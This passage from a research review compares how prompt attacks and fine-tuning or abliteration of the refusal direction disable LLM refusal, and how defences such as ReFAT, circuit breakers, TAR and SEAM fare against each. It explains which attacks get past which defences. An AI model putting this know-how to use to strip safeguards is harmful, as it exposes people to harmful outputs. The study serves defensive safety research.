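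The same idea could help to compare prompt attacks with weight attacks. Researchers could stop fine-tuning a model while it still refuses some harmful requests, then check whether a suffix unlocks the same requests in the original model as fine-tuning did. They would first have to adjust for how easy each request is to unlock in general, which they could estimate from other models. Any remaining agreement would be harder to explain by overall robustness, though it still wouldn't identify the component involved.

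The absence of a correlation is just as ambiguous. If fine-tuning in the example also disabled A, but succeeded every time on all three models, its success rate would not vary and so could not correlate with the suffix's. Harmful fine-tuning often succeeds almost every time. The lack of a clear correlation in the nine refusal models is therefore weak evidence against a shared target, and the small sample weakens it further.

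## Whether a defence against one kind of attack stops the other

Another way to compare two attacks is to train a model to resist one and then try the other. If an adversarial suffix and harmful fine-tuning disable refusal in the same way, protection against the suffix should also make fine-tuning harder. Training a model to refuse without the refusal direction r stops several prompt attacks, but defences built against prompt attacks offer little protection against a determined fine-tuning attack. Protection often fails to transfer even between two attacks that change the model's weights.

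### Learning to refuse partway through an answer

If safety training mainly protects the first few tokens of an answer, an obvious remedy is to train the model to refuse later as well. Qi and colleagues did this with "safety recovery examples", each made from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to refuse straight after the request half of the time, and after the first k tokens of the harmful answer the other half, with k chosen at random between 1 and 100. The later refusals make the text read oddly, because it switches from harmful instructions to an apology partway through.

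Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 of these examples, mixed with ordinary instructions and the model's own earlier answers to them. The success rate of prefilling attacks then fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. The success rate of adversarial suffixes, which they optimised separately against each model, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on their main set of instructions.

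The same defence was much less effective against harmful fine-tuning. The table shows attack success rates after several kinds of fine-tuning. The last two columns show runs in which the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model | After recovery training | Original, gradual start | After recovery training, gradual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
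| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase (tested with the phrase) | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| Harmless summarisation | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |

Recovery training made harmful fine-tuning less effective, but the attack still worked more than half the time. Much of the protection against the persona attack disappeared when the learning rate started low, because the attack was already weaker on the original model. Recovery training did not consistently protect against the attack with a trigger phrase.

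Some of the benefit may come from extra refusal training, since half of the recovery examples are ordinary refusals. But there is also reason to expect only partial transfer. Fine-tuning affects unlikely tokens most, and recovery training makes the later tokens of a harmful answer less likely, so an attacker's fine-tuning will act most strongly on the predictions that the defence changed. An attacker who only writes prompts can't reverse the defence in this way.

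### Training without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues based a defence on their finding that prompt attacks lower r. Their method, ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training), removes r from the activations on a random share of harmful training requests but still trains the model to refuse them, so the model has to learn to refuse using other information. Because training can change r, ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. At test time, the model runs normally, with r left in place.

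ReFAT protects against several prompt attacks, even though its training doesn't include any. On Mistral-7B, it cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 63.5% to 16.6%, and that of PAIR, which rewrites the request, from 69.7% to 21.8%. Training on the same refusals with r left in place reduced these rates only to 57.5% and 43.4%. When Yu and colleagues removed r, the defended Mistral complied 21.1% of the time instead of 85.6%. ReFAT models answered harmless requests that sound dangerous about as often as models given ordinary refusal training, so the protection doesn't seem to come from general caution.

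We would expect this if prompt attacks and abliteration, which permanently removes r, both target r. But defences that aren't aimed at r can stop suffixes too. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for the change to the residual stream that most encourages a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite it. On Llama-3-8B, LAT cut the success rate of GCG from 27.1% to 9.1%, slightly better than ReFAT's 13.3%. But removing r still worked 45.0% of the time on the LAT model, compared with 10.4% on the ReFAT model. A model can therefore become resistant to suffixes while still depending on r.

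Some suffixes also still worked on the ReFAT models. In the examples that Yu and colleagues examined, these suffixes often made the model answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues had computed r from ordinary English instructions, so r may not have captured how the model detects harm in other kinds of text.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, combined removing r with recovery training in a method called DeepRefusal. During training, they removed r at random layers and token positions and began some answers with 20 to 25 harmful tokens. They also tested each part separately on Llama-3-8B, which makes their results useful for comparing attacks.

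| Training | GCG | CodeAttack | Prefilling | Removal of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 62.0% | 58.8% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 50.0% | 46.7% | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Refusals with r removed | 50.0% | 5.2% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Training on harmful openings stopped prefilling attacks but had little effect on abliteration, which removes the refusal direction r. Training with r removed stopped abliteration but had little effect on prefilling. This is good evidence that the two attacks disable refusal differently.

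Training without r also cut CodeAttack's success rate to nearly zero. Chua and colleagues found that CodeAttack prompts barely activated the refusal direction, so a model that can refuse without r should resist them better.

GCG worked half the time with either part of the training alone, but almost never with both. Suffixes may both lower r and make an agreeable opening more likely, so blocking one effect would leave the other. The GCG result is less certain than the others because Xie and colleagues tested it on only 100 requests, and GCG's search can vary a lot between runs. GCG succeeded 24.0% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B, less than on three of the four models in the table.

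The pattern was also less clear on other models. On Mistral-7B, CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time against DeepRefusal. On Llama-2-7B, Xie and colleagues computed a new refusal direction from the defended model, and attacks that removed it succeeded 36.9% of the time. Some of the refusal in the defended model apparently now depended on another direction that an attacker could remove.

They also tried recomputing r during training, as ReFAT does. Removing r from Llama-3-8B after this training still worked 75.8% of the time, far more than the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues reported for ReFAT. The two experiments differ in other ways, but ReFAT's protection against abliteration may depend heavily on training details.

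Chua and colleagues' defence, HARC, links the harmfulness and refusal directions so that the model refuses more reliably when it recognises harm. This doesn't obviously protect against an attacker who can edit the weights, and it might even make both directions easier to remove at once.

### Circuit breakers

In 2024, Zou and colleagues proposed a defence that targets the production of harmful answers instead of the decision to refuse. They called it representation rerouting, or "circuit breakers". For harmful text, training minimises

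max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)),

where h_old is the original model's activation and h_new is the defended model's. The loss reaches zero when the two vectors are perpendicular, at which point the model can no longer use its old internal state to continue the harmful answer. For harmless text, a second loss keeps h_new close to h_old. A defended model that starts a harmful answer often drifts into gibberish.

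Circuit breakers reduced compliance under prompt attacks by 87% to 90% in Zou and colleagues' tests. Later that year, Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate against them with an embedding attack, which optimises the vectors that normally represent input tokens. These vectors don't have to match real words, so the attack can search a much larger space than a suffix search can. The attack doesn't change the weights, so it can't have worked by undoing the defence's training.

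In Xie and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers reduced the success rate of GCG from 24.0% to zero and of prefilling from 86.8% to 0.6%, but CodeAttack still succeeded 45.7% of the time. When they removed a refusal direction computed from the defended model, only 1.2% of harmful requests succeeded, but removing the original model's direction raised this to 48.0%. On Llama-2-7B, removing the defended model's direction was more effective, with 66.0% of harmful requests succeeding compared with 7.9% for the original model's direction. An attacker with access to the weights could try both directions, so testing only one can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

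Che and colleagues used representation rerouting to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. The model then answered 26% of questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Their best prompt attack raised this only to 28%, but their best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. However, this result concerns the removal of knowledge, not refusal.

### Fine-tuning the defended models

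In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested refusal directly by running nine attacks on 21 open models. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless text, and the ninth was an embedding attack. For each fine-tuning attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%.

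Models defended with ReFAT, circuit breakers or LAT refused roughly 9% to 13% of harmful requests after the malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Their resistance to suffix attacks did not make their refusals more durable under the malicious attacks.

For ReFAT, this could mean that fine-tuning disables something other than r, or that it disables both r and the new signals that ReFAT taught the model to use. Kabir and Tiganj's repair experiments make the first explanation plausible, since restoring r did not bring back refusals after harmful fine-tuning. But those models had also suffered heavy general damage. Hossain and colleagues' results don't settle the question either, because they measured only the models' behaviour.

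The strongest defence in this comparison was TAR (tampering attack resistance), which simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. The TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests after the malicious attacks. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of the drop occurred because the model often didn't answer in the requested format, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 0.24.

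Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models with about eight billion parameters. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences reduced general test scores on the Llama models to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. On each of the original 21 models, the most successful attack scored above 0.74, and on 14 of them that attack was a form of Murphy and colleagues' jailbreak-tuning.

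### Defences built against fine-tuning

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can change the training procedure itself. Qi and colleagues designed one such procedure, constrained fine-tuning, to protect the first few words of an answer. It multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position t by

w_t = 2σ(β_t[log p_original − log p_current]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here p_original and p_current are the probabilities that the original and current models give to that token of the training answer. At first the two probabilities are equal, so w_t is 1 and training proceeds normally. As the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model, w_t shrinks, and a larger β_t makes it shrink faster.

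If fine-tuning has raised a harmful token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the weight w_t depends on the token's position. For the first token, β_t is 0.5 and w_t is about 0.18. For tokens two to five, β_t is 2 and w_t is about 0.0002, so training has almost stopped pushing the token's probability up. After the fifth token, β_t is 0.1 and w_t is about 0.77, so training continues at nearly its usual strength.

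On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this reduced the success rate of harmful fine-tuning from 88.9% to 4.6% and of identity-shifting fine-tuning from 79.5% to 8.1%. The model still learned harmless tasks about as well, except for a small loss in mathematics. Applying the weak constraint to every token left the success rate of harmful fine-tuning at 86.2%, so the protection comes mostly from the strong constraint on the opening of the response.

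Both attacks therefore seem to depend on changing the opening words, even though Leong and colleagues found that they affect the model's internal refusal signal differently. The constraint worked well only when training started gradually. Without a gradual start, harmful fine-tuning still succeeded 29.1% of the time and identity-shifting 69.6%. The constraint has no effect at the first step, when w_t is 1, so a few large steps can damage refusal before the constraint starts to work.

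Constrained fine-tuning works only if the provider runs the training, because someone who has the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. It also offers no obvious protection against prompt attacks, because it keeps the model's opening words close to those of the original, so a suffix that worked on the original may well still work.

Defences for models with public weights have to be built into the weights before release. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two of them, TAR and SEAM, against abliteration and prefilling. SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Its training pushes the gradient of the harmful loss, g_harm, to point away from the gradient of the loss on harmless text, g_safe. When an attacker takes a small training step of size η to reduce the harmful loss, the harmless loss changes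 by about

−η(g_harm · g_safe).

For example, if g_harm = (1, 0), g_safe = (−0.8, 0.6) and η = 0.1, one step of the attacker's training raises the harmless loss by 0.08. As the attacker keeps training, the model should become worse at everything. Abliteration doesn't follow the harmful gradient, so there is little reason to expect the trap to work against it.

The results on Llama-3.1-8B fit this expectation. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% against SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR. Prefilling raised it only to 6% against SEAM and 9% against TAR. Across three sizes of Llama model, abliteration multiplied the success rate by about four to five against TAR and by between about 8 and 36 against SEAM.

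The comparison favours abliteration, however, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 combinations of layer and edit strength for each request and counted the attack as a success if any of them worked. They gave prefilling a single attempt with one generic opening, and that opening worked only 20% of the time on the undefended model. When the researchers chose one abliteration setting in advance using other requests, it succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, barely above the 5% without an attack. Prefilling was more effective on a small Qwen model with SEAM, where it raised the success rate from 1% to 34%, higher than the 27% it reached without the defence.

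Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR resists better because it separates harmful and harmless requests more clearly inside the model. They base this on activations measured after the model had written 128 tokens. By then, the activations also reflect whether the model is writing a refusal or a harmful answer, so the clearer separation could result from refusing rather than cause it.

They also built their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, ART repeatedly abliterates a copy of the model, measures how easily the copy produces harmful answers, and updates the original model to make such answers less likely after abliteration. On Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% and of prefilling from 20% to 5%. The ART model also refused 11% of ordinary instructions, up from zero, so its resistance to prefilling may partly come from refusing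 more requests in general.

The next table compares these results. Each pair of percentages shows the attack success rate first without the defence, then with it. For circuit breakers and DeepRefusal, "removal of r" uses the original model's direction.

| Defence | Prompt-attack result | Weight-attack result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training, Llama-2-7B | Five-token prefilling: 42.1% → 2.8% | Harmful fine-tuning: 88.9% → 55.2% |
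| Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B | GCG: 24.0% → 0.0% | Removal of r: 92.5% → 48.0%. Malicious tampering: about as few refusals as without the defence |
| ReFAT, Llama-3-8B | GCG: 27.1% → 13.3% | Removal of r: 53.3% → 10.4%. Malicious tampering: about as few refusals as without the defence |
| DeepRefusal, Llama-3-8B | GCG: 24.0% → 2.0% | Removal of r: 92.5% → 0.4%. Fine-tuning: outside the study's scope |
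| Constrained fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B | Not designed for prompt attacks | Harmful fine-tuning: 88.9% → 4.6%, if the provider runs the training |
| SEAM, Llama-3.1-8B | Generic prefilling: 20% → 6% | Abliteration: 99% → 98%. Harmful fine-tuning: 76.6% → 73.4% |
| TAR, Llama-3.1-8B | Generic prefilling: 20% → 9% | Abliteration: 99% → 83%. Harmful fine-tuning: 76.6% → 50.4% |
| ART | Generic prefilling, Gemma 3 1B: 20% → 5% | Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration: 99% → 65%. Harmful fine-tuning: 76.6% → 76.8% |

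The abliteration figures for SEAM and TAR are higher here than in the text above because they come from a second experiment, in which a different model judged the answers. TAR's rate was 26% in the first experiment and 83% in the second, although both used BeaverTails requests. The figures are therefore comparable only within the same experiment.

### How much the attacker's power explains

In most of these studies, a defence against prompt attacks failed against fine-tuning. This could be because the attacks disable different things, or because fine-tuning is the stronger attack.

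A defence can stop one attack but not the other even when both lower the same refusal signal. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses when the signal exceeds 3, and a harmful request normally produces a signal of 6. A suffix can lower the signal by at most 4, while a long fine-tuning run can lower it by 20. Without a defence, the suffix brings the signal down to 2 and the model complies. A defence that raises the original signal to 9 stops the suffix, which now leaves it at 5, but doesn't stop fine-tuning, which can still lower it below 3.

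The embedding attack gets past circuit breakers, a defence that stops most ordinary jailbreak prompts. Like those prompts, it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The main difference is that the attacker has more freedom in choosing the input.

Hossain and colleagues also tuned the settings of two defences against a weaker version of their fine-tuning attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster, a defence that trains the model so that a harmful training step has less effect, then reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences, so testing only that attack would have missed Booster's effect on the weaker one.

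The studies of ReFAT and circuit breakers need the same kind of test. Researchers could fine-tune a ReFAT model one step at a time and count the steps needed to reach a given attack success rate. If ReFAT slowed the attack no more than ordinary refusal training did, that would be much better evidence that suffixes and fine-tuning have different targets.

Differences in strength can't explain every failure, though. If two attacks differed only in how far they lowered one signal, any defence that stopped the stronger attack would also stop the weaker one. But Xie and colleagues found that one kind of training stopped prefilling but not the removal of r, while the other did the reverse. Whichever attack is stronger, one of these results contradicts the single-signal explanation.

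Abliteration and harmful fine-tuning show a similar reversal. ART resists abliteration better than TAR does but is worse at resisting fine-tuning. Both attackers can change the weights, so access doesn't explain the difference. TAR cut the fine-tuning attack's success by 26 percentage points, which shows that a defence could weaken the attack, but ART didn't reduce its success at all. This is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't work only by doing what abliteration does, although Kuo and colleagues tested just one model.

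These studies complete only half of the same test for suffixes and harmful fine-tuning. Several defences stop suffixes but not fine-tuning, perhaps because fine-tuning is more powerful. The other half requires a defence that withstands fine-tuning but not suffixes. A good first step would be a proper suffix search against TAR, since Kuo and colleagues used only one generic prefill as their prompt attack on TAR and SEAM.
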